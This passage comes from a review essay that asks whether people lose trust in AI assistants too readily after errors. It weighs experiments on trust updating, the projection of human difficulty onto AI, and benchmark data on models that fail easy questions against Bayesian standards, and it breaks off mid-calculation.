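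Another check is that a rational person can't expect their belief to rise or fall on average. In the mixture example, a failure has a probability of about 0.35% and would raise the chance that the assistant is flawed from 5% to 72%, while a success would lower it to 4.8%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average to the original 5%. So if trust falls on average across many users, they are either updating badly or started with wrong expectations.

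Molavi stresses that this test can't show which. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, for example, people's expectations of the model clearly drifted downward after they watched it, but the drift brought those expectations closer to the truth.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) develops a more sensitive test from the same rule. The test measures movement as the sum of squared changes in a belief $\pi$, and uncertainty as $\pi(1-\pi)$. For someone who follows Bayes' rule and understands how the evidence arises, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

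Suppose a user's belief that the assistant is flawed goes from 20% to 60% after an error, to 25% after some good answers, to 65% after another error and finally back to 20%. The total movement, measured by adding up the squared changes, is about 0.65, yet the user ends up as uncertain as they began. For an ideal observer who began at 20%, total movement would average at most 0.16, even if they ended up certain. One such history could be chance, but an average this high across many users would show that they were overreacting or neglecting base rates. When Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than 3,000 forecasters of world events, they found about 20% too much movement.

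Researchers can use this test without knowing what evidence people saw, so it is attractive for studying AI products outside the laboratory. It is simplest to apply to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an assistant is flawed. Trust researchers more often ask people how likely the AI is to be right next time. To apply the test to those answers, they also need to know how uncertain each person is about the AI's reliability.

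## How people's reactions compare with the ideal observer

Biswas and colleagues found that people's beliefs moved only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. If people lost too much trust after AI errors, their beliefs would move further than the rule prescribes. The finding therefore counts against the bias view, but how strongly depends on where the one-half figure comes from.

### How far people move

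Biswas and colleagues inferred the weight $n$ of each participant's initial belief from the hypothetical questions mentioned in the previous section. After trial $t$, the counting model changes the estimate by

$$\frac{f_t - m_{t-1}}{n+t},$$

where $f_t$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $m_{t-1}$ is the model's estimate before the trial. The researchers then fitted a line relating people's actual changes to the prescribed ones. A slope of 1 would mean that people moved as far as the ideal observer. The slope was 0.52 for the 3,430 changes where the hypothetical answers passed the strictest checks, and between 0.47 and 0.49 when the researchers included more of the data.

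Because $n$ comes from participants' own predictions, the slope means that people moved roughly half as far as they had said they would. They may have reacted too weakly, or reacted sensibly after exaggerating how much one answer would sway them. Careless answers to the hypothetical questions would probably also pull the slope below 1, even if everyone updated correctly.

The figure also combines errors and successes, and the paper gives no separate slopes for them. Suppose the AI is right half the time, and the ideal observer would gain 5 points of trust after a success and lose 5 after an error. A participant who gains and loses 2.6 points has a slope of 0.52. A participant who loses the full 5 points after an error but gains only 0.2 after a success has the same slope, because the researchers first subtracted each participant's average change, which leaves only the gap between the two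 reactions. The result is therefore compatible with people reacting much more strongly to errors than to successes. But with a slope this low, people whose trust is above 50% could have overreacted to errors only slightly, if at all, unless they also lost trust after successes.

Errors on one task did little damage to trust on the next. The researchers estimated that the 60-point gap in the AI's accuracy between pictures and grammar changed people's starting belief on the following task by only about 5 points. People's beliefs on one task were more strongly linked to their beliefs on the next, but this link nearly disappeared when the researchers compared each participant only with themselves. This suggests that much of the link came from some people being more trusting than others throughout, although the check is weak because each person had only two transitions between tasks.

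Participants' reliance on the AI also changed only moderately with their trust in it. In the researchers' main model, a drop in trust from 95% to 50% would cut the odds that a participant let the AI answer by slightly more than half.

### Whether failures count for too much

Earlier research on automation found that trust changes more after failures than after successes. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people tried to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. They then got a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Over 40 rounds, trust fell by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points after a wrong recommendation and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 after a correct one.

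This asymmetry is no larger than the ideal observer's. At 80% trust, a failure lowers the counting model's estimate four times as much as a success raises it. In these participants, a failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it.

The final level of trust is more informative. It averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. If the ratings were percentages, people ended 6 to 13 points too low. In Guo and Yang's model, trust would settle at these levels if each failure counted 1.4 to 2 times as much as a success, which would be a real but modest bias. However, the scale ran from no trust to complete trust, so a rating of 74 need not mean the person expected the aid to be right 74% of the time.

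*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* also describes two patterns as biases, but only the first clearly is one. People tend to forgive harmless errors. Trust fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led to a wrong final answer, but by 3.7 when the participant ignored the advice and got the answer right. The second pattern, which the paper calls a contrast effect, is easier to defend as rational. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant's own first answer had been wrong, compared with 1.2 when it had been right. Wrong advice lowered trust somewhat more when the first answer had been right, though that difference could be chance. Whether people first answered correctly is evidence of how hard the question was, and an ideal observer learns most about an aid when it gets hard questions right or easy ones wrong.

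*Learning to Trust* gives more direct evidence that people weigh an error by what it reveals. Its 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and the participant judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time in every group. In one group it was overconfident, typically reporting about 88% confidence when right and 50% when wrong. In another it was underconfident, typically reporting 50% when right and 12% when wrong.

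The study models a person's estimate $v$ that the AI is right, given its stated confidence $c$, as

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $b$ is baseline trust, and $w$ is how much the person responds to stated confidence. After each answer, $b$ changes by a learning rate times the person's surprise, which is $1-v$ if the AI was right and $-v$ if it was wrong. The fitted learning rates for baseline trust were as follows.

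| AI | Rate after an error | Rate after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Underconfident | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The rate was higher after whichever outcome revealed more. If people simply gave bad news more weight, it would have been higher after errors in both rows. When the AI stated 50% confidence, people initially trusted it slightly more than that figure justified, and they expected higher confidence to mean higher accuracy. Those with the overconfident AI had to learn from its confident errors that its stated confidence was too high, while those with the underconfident AI had to learn from correct answers given with low confidence that it was too low. In a third group, where stated confidence was roughly symmetrical around 50%, the two rates were closer together.

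Learning rates explain only a small part of why a confident error reduces trust so much. Suppose a participant starts with $b = 0.6$ and $w = 0.6$, close to the fitted averages, and the overconfident AI reports 90% confidence. The participant then thinks the AI has an 87% chance of being right. An error lowers $b$ by 0.40, about ten times the 0.04 that a success adds. The higher learning rate for errors accounts for a factor of 1.6, and the rest comes from an error being much more surprising than a success.

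The rates are only suggestive. The researchers fitted them separately for each group, and baseline trust had to fall in one group and rise in the other, so the rates may partly reflect the direction in which people learned. The study also doesn't calculate an ideal observer's rates, but it does give the best cut-off for believing the AI. With the overconfident AI, this was a stated confidence of 75%, and the fitted averages imply that participants finished with a cut-off of about 66%. With the underconfident AI, the best cut-off was 25%, and participants finished at about 29%. So people were still a little too trusting of the overconfident AI and too distrustful of the underconfident one, as we would expect if they had learned in the right direction but not quite far enough.

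Some people lost trust in the AI without learning how its errors related to its confidence. In a fourth group, where the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence, 44% of participants never learned the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who never learned it adjusted their baseline trust about as fast as the successful learners did, but they kept assuming that a confident AI is more likely to be right.

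### Errors that look obvious or severe

The errors in these experiments were ordinary misses. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* looks for errors closer to absurd answers, using data from people who judged whether someone in a photograph was over 21. Participants were never told whether the AI was right, so the researchers had to infer when it would have seemed obviously wrong. They counted cases in which the participant was at least 90% sure, the AI disagreed, and the participant revised their belief by no more than 5 points, having revised a belief at least once before. These conditions were met in 3,122 of about 60,000 judgments.

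People were 11 percentage points less likely to revise their belief on the task after such an event. But when the researchers compared each participant with themselves, and adjusted for the round and the judgment the person then faced, the difference shrank to 0.7 points, which could be chance. Most of the original difference seems to come from participants who seldom revised anyway. One of the two other measures the researchers tried, how far people moved towards the AI's advice, still showed a small but statistically significant drop.

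The same data show that people give an AI that contradicts them too much credit when they are nearly certain and too little when they are unsure. The researchers told half of the participants that the AI says "over 21" for 83% of people who are over 21 and for 30% of those who are not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. If the AI's opinion is independent of the participant's own, given the person's true age, Bayes' rule would raise a belief of 2.5% to about 7%. In the full sample, people who began at an average of 2.5% moved to 32%. Those who began between 40% and 50% should have moved up by about 24 points but moved up by 8.

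People who reported near-certainty may have been less sure than they said, which would make their large revisions more reasonable. Still, when the AI contradicted a firm belief, the average participant moved towards the AI. Someone who sees the car-wash answer moves away from it, presumably because they can check the answer themselves, which nobody can do with a stranger's age.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied how serious an error was. Their 364 participants played either military operators or social media moderators and watched an AI classify 14 images. In most groups the AI made one mistake, always a false alarm. An earlier panel of 117 people had rated how severe each false alarm would be. Average trust on a five-point scale was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared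 with 3.35 when a mild error came last.

In the counting model, 13 successes and 1 failure lead to the same trust regardless of their order or how serious the failure is. Someone who suspects that the classifier is changing could reasonably give a late error more weight. With the discount factor of 0.95 from the previous section, an error on the last image would count about twice as much as one on the first. But that reasoning applies equally to mild errors, which did not visibly reduce trust more when they came last.

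The precaution view explains the result better. The significant differences were all in the military setting, where a severe false alarm could cost lives. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." This person was aware of the base rate but thought severity mattered more. Giving severity more weight is sensible when deciding whether to rely on a system, but not when estimating how often it errs. The study measured trust on a single scale, so it can't separate these two judgments, and it gives no standard for how far trust should have fallen.

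### The same record from a machine and a person

According to the bias view, people also judge machines more harshly than humans. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) tested how 900 people reacted to identical records from different sources. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. The researchers attributed the sequences to AI models predicting share prices, to people making the same predictions, or to dice rolls that had to beat an unknown number. After each sequence, participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success.

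The researchers measured how much more often people counted on a success after a mostly successful sequence than after the same sequence with successes and failures swapped. The difference was 61 percentage points for human forecasters, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. So people drew slightly weaker conclusions from an AI's record than from a person's. This 5-point gap could have been due to chance according to the simplest test, but a regression using every decision detected it. The regression also showed that after mostly failures, people were slightly more willing to count on the AI than on a human.

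Dietvorst and colleagues found the reverse, but the tasks differed in a way that may matter. Their participants chose between the model and a human forecaster, usually themselves, while participants in the study by Herold and colleagues had only one source to judge at this stage. When the latter participants chose a source for one more round, feedback on their own results affected those who had been judging an AI and those who had been judging humans similarly. Of those who had been judging an AI, 65% stayed with AI after good results and 47% after bad ones. Of those who had been judging humans, 25% and 12% stayed with a human.

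It is clear what an ideal observer would do only in the case of the dice. The number to beat stayed the same within a sequence, so many successes meant it was probably low. An ideal observer would count on a success after every mostly successful sequence and after none of their mostly unsuccessful mirror images, a difference of 100 percentage points. The difference for participants was 30 points, partly because they expected luck to even out. The AI and human forecasters can't be judged against the same standard, because participants could not know whether skill at predicting share prices lasts.

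A smaller experiment also suggests that people learn less from machines. Wohlschlegel, Jaki and colleagues (2026), in *I Drift Away Therefore I Am In Decisional Conflict*, tracked the mouse movements of 50 people over 900 decisions. Participants' cursors wandered more and they responded later when they relied on human advice, and the reverse held when they relied on algorithmic advice. The researchers read the wandering as a sign that people were revising their beliefs, and suggest that this difference could produce algorithm aversion. It might do so if people who form a bad opinion of an algorithm then stop learning about it and keep that opinion too long. But the wandering could equally reflect indecision, and it doesn't show whether anyone's belief changed by the right amount.

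### Weak evidence and strong evidence

People may update too little in these experiments and still overreact elsewhere. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people evidence of 16 strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People overreacted to evidence that was right less than about 64% of the time (a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.8) and underreacted to stronger evidence. They treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. Earlier researchers had mostly missed this overreaction. A survey listed more than 500 versions of such experiments, and none used evidence that was right less than 60% of the time.

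Augenblick and colleagues propose that people are unsure how informative a piece of evidence is, so their guesses shift towards a moderate strength. Their estimates imply that when the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is $S$, people behave on average as if it were $0.88\,S^{0.76}$. The table applies this formula to a user who thinks there is a 5% chance that an assistant is unreliable and then sees an error.

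| True likelihood ratio of the error | Ratio as the user treats it | Correct belief that the assistant is unreliable | User's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 1.4 | 1.47 | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 34% | 22% |
| 50 | 12 | 72% | 39% |

The formula comes from abstract problems with even starting odds, so the exact figures are only illustrative, but they show that overreacting to weak evidence does not by itself make trust collapse. Under the earlier assumptions, the car-wash answer in early 2026 had a ratio of at most about 1.4, and a user with this bias would end up only 0.3 percentage points too suspicious. The bias has much more effect when the evidence is strong, and it then leaves people too trusting.

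Weak evidence could still do harm if it accumulates. Suppose the same user sees 20 unrelated errors in their news feed, each with a ratio of 1.1. Together, the errors should raise the chance of unreliability from 5% to 26%, but someone who treats each ratio as 1.16 would reach 50%. This may overstate the effect, because Augenblick and colleagues also found that people underreact to the number of signals.

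Their result fits some of the AI experiments. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, an error was seven times as likely from the AI at its worst as from the AI at its best, and a success was three times as likely from the AI at its best. The formula predicts underreaction to both, but only by about a quarter for the error and a seventh for the success, so it explains the direction of the finding but only part of its size. It also fits the weak response of people who were undecided about someone's age. It can't explain why people who were nearly certain changed their beliefs so much when given the same advice, because the formula depends only on the strength of the evidence. A better explanation may be that they neglected their own starting belief.

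### What laboratory errors lack

Biswas and colleagues used a simulated AI that got 12 of 30 answers wrong, and the one in *Learning to Trust* was wrong half the time. Participants in such experiments soon come to expect errors. Someone whose assistant has worked well for months confidently expects it to be right, so a failure may produce a different kind of reaction, such as the change of paradigm that Ortoleva describes.

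The errors were also ordinary. A wrong guess about dots or a misremembered picture gives no reason to think that the system lacks common sense. Even the severe false alarms in the study by Freel and colleagues were mistakes that people could imagine a tired operator making. An answer that nobody would expect from a competent adult might change people's idea of what the machine is, and a rating of its accuracy on the next trial would measure only part of that change.

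Vivid errors were also unlikely to distort memory in these experiments. Most lasted less than an hour, and several asked participants for a new judgment after every answer, which kept the overall record in mind. Outside the laboratory, users aren't asked for a judgment after each reply, and many of the errors they remember happened to other people and were shared because they were funny.

These differences could easily make real reactions larger, but not always less rational, because an unexpected or senseless error may deserve a bigger response than a routine miss. A fair test would therefore vary how vivid the error is while keeping its value as evidence constant. Researchers could let people use a real assistant for several weeks, then show one random group an absurd mistake and another group a dull mistake that is equally good evidence of unreliability. They could then ask both groups,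 that day and a month later, to forecast how the assistant would do on a set of new tasks. If the first group's forecasts were lower and less accurate, vividness would be the cause.

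## How people read errors on easy tasks

Errors on easy tasks resemble the mistakes that make people give up on an AI more closely than ordinary misses do. In an early study of such errors by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid, which in one experiment missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. According to Müller's (2025) summary of the result in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, people tend to distrust a detector and underestimate its reliability when it fails on images that look easy to them.

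Underestimating an aid's reliability is a factual mistake, so this finding supports the bias view more directly than a fall in trust alone would. But unless someone tells people the right answer each time, they notice more of the aid's errors on easy images than on hard ones. An aid that errs on easy images may seem less accurate simply because its users catch more of its errors.

Müller asked 33 people to judge a simulated AI whose job was to highlight everyone near a railway track. Each participant watched 48 sequences of ten images and rated the AI from 0 to 100 for each sequence. The average rating was 95.0 when the AI highlighted everyone, 66.2 when it missed someone who was hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed someone in plain sight. Most of the drop came from missing anyone at all, and missing someone in plain sight lowered the rating by about 12 points more.

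Even those 12 points may not be a reaction to how easy the task was. People who are hard to see tend to be further from the train, so missing them is less dangerous. They also tend to appear early in a sequence, so the AI was merely slow to find them, whereas it often lost an obvious person it had already found. Danger certainly affected the ratings, even though Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge it. When the AI missed someone hard to see, its average rating was 36 if that person was close to the train and in its path, and 82 if they were far away and out of its path.

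Participants also rated each image separately. Across the ten images, these ratings averaged only 5.5 points lower for obvious misses than for understandable ones. More than half of the extra penalty therefore appeared only when people judged the sequence as a whole. A few images with glaring errors may have dominated their overall impression, as the bias view would predict. Or participants may have reasonably objected to the AI losing track of someone, which can't be seen in any single image.

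### Projecting human difficulty onto machines

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) offers a theory of why errors on easy tasks reduce trust so much. It assumes that people judge one another roughly as in the earlier item-response calculation, taking failure on an easy problem as strong evidence of low ability and success on a hard one as strong evidence of high ability.

Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people reason about AI in the same way but use the wrong scale of difficulty, a habit they call human projection. If a task has difficulty $\delta_H$ for humans and $\delta_A$ for the AI, people act as if its difficulty for the AI were

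$$\lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A,$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection).

In the earlier example of a strong and a weak assistant, suppose a question is easy for people (difficulty −2) but hard for AI systems (difficulty 3). With $\lambda$ at 0.8, a user treats the question as having difficulty −1, and so thinks the weak assistant is 5.7 times as likely as the strong one to fail it, when the correct figure is 1.3. If the user initially saw a 5% chance that their assistant was weak, a failure raises that estimate to 23%, when it should rise only to 6.4%.

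This user has reasoned as the diagnostic view recommends, but from a false premise about how often a strong assistant would fail such a question. They haven't neglected the base rate or given a vivid memory too much weight. The premise can even be a sensible guess, because someone with only a vague idea of what machines find hard should rely partly on what they know about people. The vaguer the idea, the larger $\lambda$ should be. Dreyfuss and Raux derive their formula from this kind of reasoning.

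To test the theory, the researchers needed tasks whose difficulty for people didn't predict how well the AI would do. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how many adults got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

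In one study, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, with a bonus for accuracy. They put it at about 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. So before seeing any results, they trusted ChatGPT too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

### What one failure or success does

Dreyfuss and Raux next asked people how likely ChatGPT was to have solved a hard problem. They then showed them whether it had solved a different problem, which was either easy or hard for people, and repeated the question.

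Confidence fell further after a failure on an easy problem than after one on a hard problem. The drop was 0.076 points smaller for each percentage point that the failed problem was harder for people. The easy and hard problems were about 68 points apart in difficulty, so failing an easy one lowered confidence by roughly 5 points more. This difference is real but far too small to explain a collapse of trust.

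Successes had a larger effect. By the same calculation, solving a hard problem raised confidence by about 13 points more than solving an easy one. Projection therefore also leads people to trust an AI too much, and this effect was the stronger one here. In an example that Dreyfuss and Raux mention, someone who hears that a chatbot has passed an MBA exam may assume that it can also count the letters in a word.

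The comparison somewhat favors successes, because people always had to predict the result on a hard problem. They may have seen success on another hard problem as more relevant than failure on an easy one.

Other participants judged a randomly chosen person instead of ChatGPT. Their ratings fell about 11 points more when the person failed an easy task than when the person failed a hard one. That drop is roughly twice the figure for ChatGPT, but this comparison included only 114 people, so the difference could be due to chance. These results don't suggest that people judge an error on an easy task more harshly when a machine makes it.

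Anyone who knew that a task's difficulty for people didn't predict ChatGPT's results would have reacted equally to failures on easy and hard tasks. Participants didn't know this, and Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. They note that typical users know very little about how an AI works, so it could be entirely rational to start from how people perform. A user who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid the mistake but might learn much more slowly.

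### After sixty results

That defence is weaker if people continue to project after they have seen plenty of evidence. In a further experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people chose 60 times between an AI and a random human, on 30 grade-school and 30 high-school problems. After each choice they saw whether their pick had solved the problem. The humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each type. At the end, participants chose who would attempt ten more problems of each type.

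The best choice was to use humans for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones.

| Final choice | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Humans for grade school, AI for high school | 14.4 |
| AI for both | 13.2 |
| Humans for both | 10.1 |

About half the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a humanlike logo and answers that appeared on screen as if someone were typing them. Of these participants, 34% chose the AI for both types of problem and 55% made the best choice. The rest worked with a "black box", which the instructions described without mentioning humans. In that group, 15% chose the AI for both types and 73% made the best choice.

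Projection explains the mistake with Morgan. People who saw it beat humans on hard problems concluded that it must beat them on easy ones too. Participants' beliefs about performance on the two types of problem were more closely linked for Morgan than for the black box, which supports this explanation. The mistake was again too much trust, but Dreyfuss and Raux had picked the success rates to make that mistake likely. Their theory predicts that if the AI had other strengths, people would reject it for both types of problem, even when it was better than humans at one.

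The evidence for the remedy is mixed. Presenting the AI as a black box also lowered people's general expectations of it, although it still reduced overuse after the researchers adjusted for this. In an earlier sample of 309 people, it reduced overuse but did not lead more people to the best choice, apparently because many misjudged which problems humans find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore labelled the problems by school level in the later experiment.

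### Equally useless answers

The mathematics experiments used ordinary wrong answers. To study absurd ones, Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a prepared answer that the website's staff have checked. When the match is wrong, the user gets a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might read about where to install one, or about the best brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a human adviser could more easily have misheard the question as one about installing a seat.

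Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real exchanges like this, in which parents rated the two answers equally useless but one mistake much more understandable. They then showed 905 current or expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Roughly half the parents saw understandable mistakes and the rest saw absurd ones.

The absurd mistakes caused an 80% larger fall than the understandable ones in people's estimates of how often Dewey is right, and a 75% larger fall in trust. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen absurd ones. Over the next three weeks, only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used it.

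This experiment comes close to a fair test of whether absurdity reduces trust, because it held constant the rest of the record and the usefulness of the wrong answers. It is less clear that the extra loss of trust was a mistake. Dewey always gives the prepared answer with the highest matching score, and it measures similarity differently than a person would. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore argue that the strangeness of a mismatch reveals little about Dewey's quality, and users do find most of its answers very useful.

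But participants didn't know how Dewey worked. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food could reasonably suspect that the chatbot understands very little. That suspicion was wrong about Dewey, but we can't tell from one chatbot whether it is usually wrong. Researchers would have to compare many chatbots and check whether those that make absurd mistakes also make more mistakes overall.

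### An experiment that found no clear extra loss

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also expected errors on easy tasks to do more damage. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to a branching diagram of seven boxes. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either all among the simplest or all among the most complex.

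Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. They would write the instructions themselves and earn 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The bidding rules gave them no reason to bid more or less than they thought this chance was worth. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But they averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

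The result doesn't rule out a modest effect. Before rounding, the difference was about 1 cent, with a margin of error of about 2 cents, so a true difference of 3 cents is plausible. That is as much as two additional errors cost.

Bids also seem to have been an insensitive measure. A risk-neutral bidder who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had just seen would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by only 6 cents, perhaps because people doubted their own ability to write the instructions. Bids that vary so little with the number of errors would probably also vary little with the kind of error.

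Anthis and colleagues asked participants before and after the tasks how useful they found AI in general, for example whether it made them more productive. Errors on simple diagrams left people with a slightly lower opinion of AI's usefulness than errors on complex ones did, though the effect was only just significant on a one-sided test.

### What could reconcile the results

The experiments also differ in how much of the AI's record people saw. Participants who watched the diagram tool fail on simple diagrams also watched it succeed on all the complex ones. Someone who expects the tool to struggle with the same diagrams people do will be dismayed by the failures but impressed by the successes.

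In the simplest item-response model, these reactions cancel exactly. After an observer sees an AI attempt a fixed set of tasks, their estimate of its ability depends only on how many it failed, not on which ones. People could therefore have projected completely and still bid the same in both groups. In the Dewey experiment, both groups saw the same three successes, so nothing offset the absurd mistakes. In the updating experiment, people saw only one result.

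The same applies outside the laboratory. A regular user who has watched an assistant solve difficult problems can weigh those successes against the car-wash answer, but someone who knows the assistant only from a viral screenshot can judge it only by that failure on an easy question.

Anthis and colleagues give another explanation. They distinguish error patterns that match people's expectations from error patterns that are clear, meaning that people can tell what the AI will and won't get right. A calculator is very unlike a person, since it is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it does.

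The diagram tool's errors were clear in this sense because participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of complexity, with all the failures at one end. A tool that failed only on simple diagrams was odd but predictable. Parents who saw Dewey answer a question about car seats with advice on baby food had no such pattern to help them predict which question it would get wrong next.

If trust depends on how clear the pattern of errors is, a strong reaction to an inexplicable error is easier to defend, because users can't avoid failures they can't predict. But Anthis and colleagues did not vary this clarity, so the explanation is still untested. They propose tying errors to something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or scattering them at random, and expect either change to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do.

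People's familiarity with AI may also matter. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on complex ones. People who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference. Anthis and colleagues found this only by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs to be replicated. But it fits the theory of projection, since people who have often heard that AI fails at simple things have less reason to judge it by human standards.

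### How far one error spreads

A user who takes an error on an easy task as a sign of low ability still has to decide which other tasks the error is relevant to. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people how a language model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their estimate of its chances of answering another correctly. The questions covered 79 kinds of task, including law, literature and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimate, so they evidently don't take every error as a sign of the system's overall ability.

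Vafa and colleagues then concentrated on pairs of questions that were more likely to change people's minds. They collected 18,972 responses and trained a model to predict when people would change their estimates. For random pairs, the model predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would probably not affect people's confidence about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer might well lower it.

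The theory of projection predicts this asymmetry, which, like the earlier asymmetries between failures and successes, is not necessarily a bias. The percentages also measure how often people change their minds, not by how much.

People generalised too readily from successes as well. Llama-2 70B, a language model from Meta, correctly worked out a footballer's final position after a series of swaps. This made people more confident that it would correctly answer an almost identical question, which it got wrong. Vafa and colleagues estimated how well people's beliefs would guide their use of eight models. GPT-4 ranked best for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. It ranked worst, by a small margin, for users who required 99% confidence, because people were overconfident about what it could do.

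*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that people generalise more broadly across topics when judging an AI than when judging a person. Its 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI, and two-thirds of them then learned the true scores. The researchers had matched the AI and human partners to have similar strengths and weaknesses, but participants still expected an AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's. Seeing the true scores did not correct this.

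This expectation misled people about the less accurate AI partners. After the first round of feedback, people lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts. They should have raised their estimates for mathematics and video games, which had been too low on average. Similarly, a wrong answer about a car wash might lower someone's confidence in an assistant's letters, even if the letters were better than they had expected.

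However, these participants were reacting to scores on whole sets of questions. The results from Vafa and colleagues suggest that one wrong answer may be too little to change how well people expect an AI to do on a distant topic. Participants also did not end up harsher on the AI overall. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points out of 12 higher than equally accurate humans, and the less accurate ones about 0.2 points higher.

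Kelly and colleagues describe it as a bias to expect an AI's abilities to be closely linked, but their experiment can't show that this expectation is wrong about real systems. To match the human partners, they chose a language model separately for each topic, so one "AI" partner's results could come from several models. A participant who assumed that a single system had produced all the scores might have been right to expect them to rise and fall together.

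## Whether language models' failures on easy questions predict failures on hard ones

Someone who loses trust in the letters an assistant writes because of its car-wash answer assumes that a system that is worse at one task tends to be worse at others. Researchers can check this with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that they give to many models.

The assumption that failures on easy questions predict failures on hard ones combines three claims. The first is that models that fail easy questions are worse overall. The second is that a model fails mostly on questions people find hard, which would make failing an easy one a bad sign. The third is that failing an easy question predicts failures in other subjects as well as the same one.

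### Easy failures and overall quality

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called ConsisEval for their paper *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* It contains 732 pairs of questions in coding, mathematics and following instructions. The hard question in each pair requires everything the easy one does and something more. For example, one easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the total number of windows. The researchers tested 19 models of the time, from small open ones to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

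Models that did badly on the easy questions also did badly on the hard ones. Ranking the models by their scores on easy coding questions gives almost the same order as ranking them by their scores on hard coding questions (a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means an identical order) or hard mathematics questions (0.97).

But a user who has seen one mistake doesn't have a score on hundreds of questions. Suppose they are using one of the 19 models and don't know which. They should expect it to solve about 43% of the hard mathematics problems. If it then fails one easy coding question, picked at random, they should lower that estimate to 29%. But if they know they have one of the four best models, the same failure should lower their estimate only from 88.5% to 87.5%.

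A failure on an easy question can suggest that an unfamiliar product runs on a very poor model, but it hardly helps to tell good models apart. Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models, failed 66% of the easy mathematics questions, while Claude 3 Opus failed 3.5%, so a failure is 19 times as probable from Llama 2 7B. The much better Llama 3 70B failed 5.1%, only 1.5 times Claude's rate, although Claude solved 94% of the hard problems and Llama 3 70B solved 81%.

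### A harder version of the same question

Yang and colleagues focused on a "consistency score", the chance that a model answers the easy question correctly given that it answered the harder version correctly. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average across the three subjects, 92.2%. More capable models were usually more consistent. The researchers suggest that people would score 100% if not for careless mistakes, but they didn't test any people.

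A user who has just seen an easy failure needs the reverse, the chance that the model can still solve the harder version. It follows from the published scores. If a model solves a share $E$ of the easy questions and $H$ of the hard ones, and its consistency score is $C$, that chance is

$$\frac{H(1-C)}{1-E}.$$

The top of the fraction is how often the model solves the hard question but fails the easy one, and the bottom is how often it fails the easy one. GPT-4 Turbo's scores give these results:

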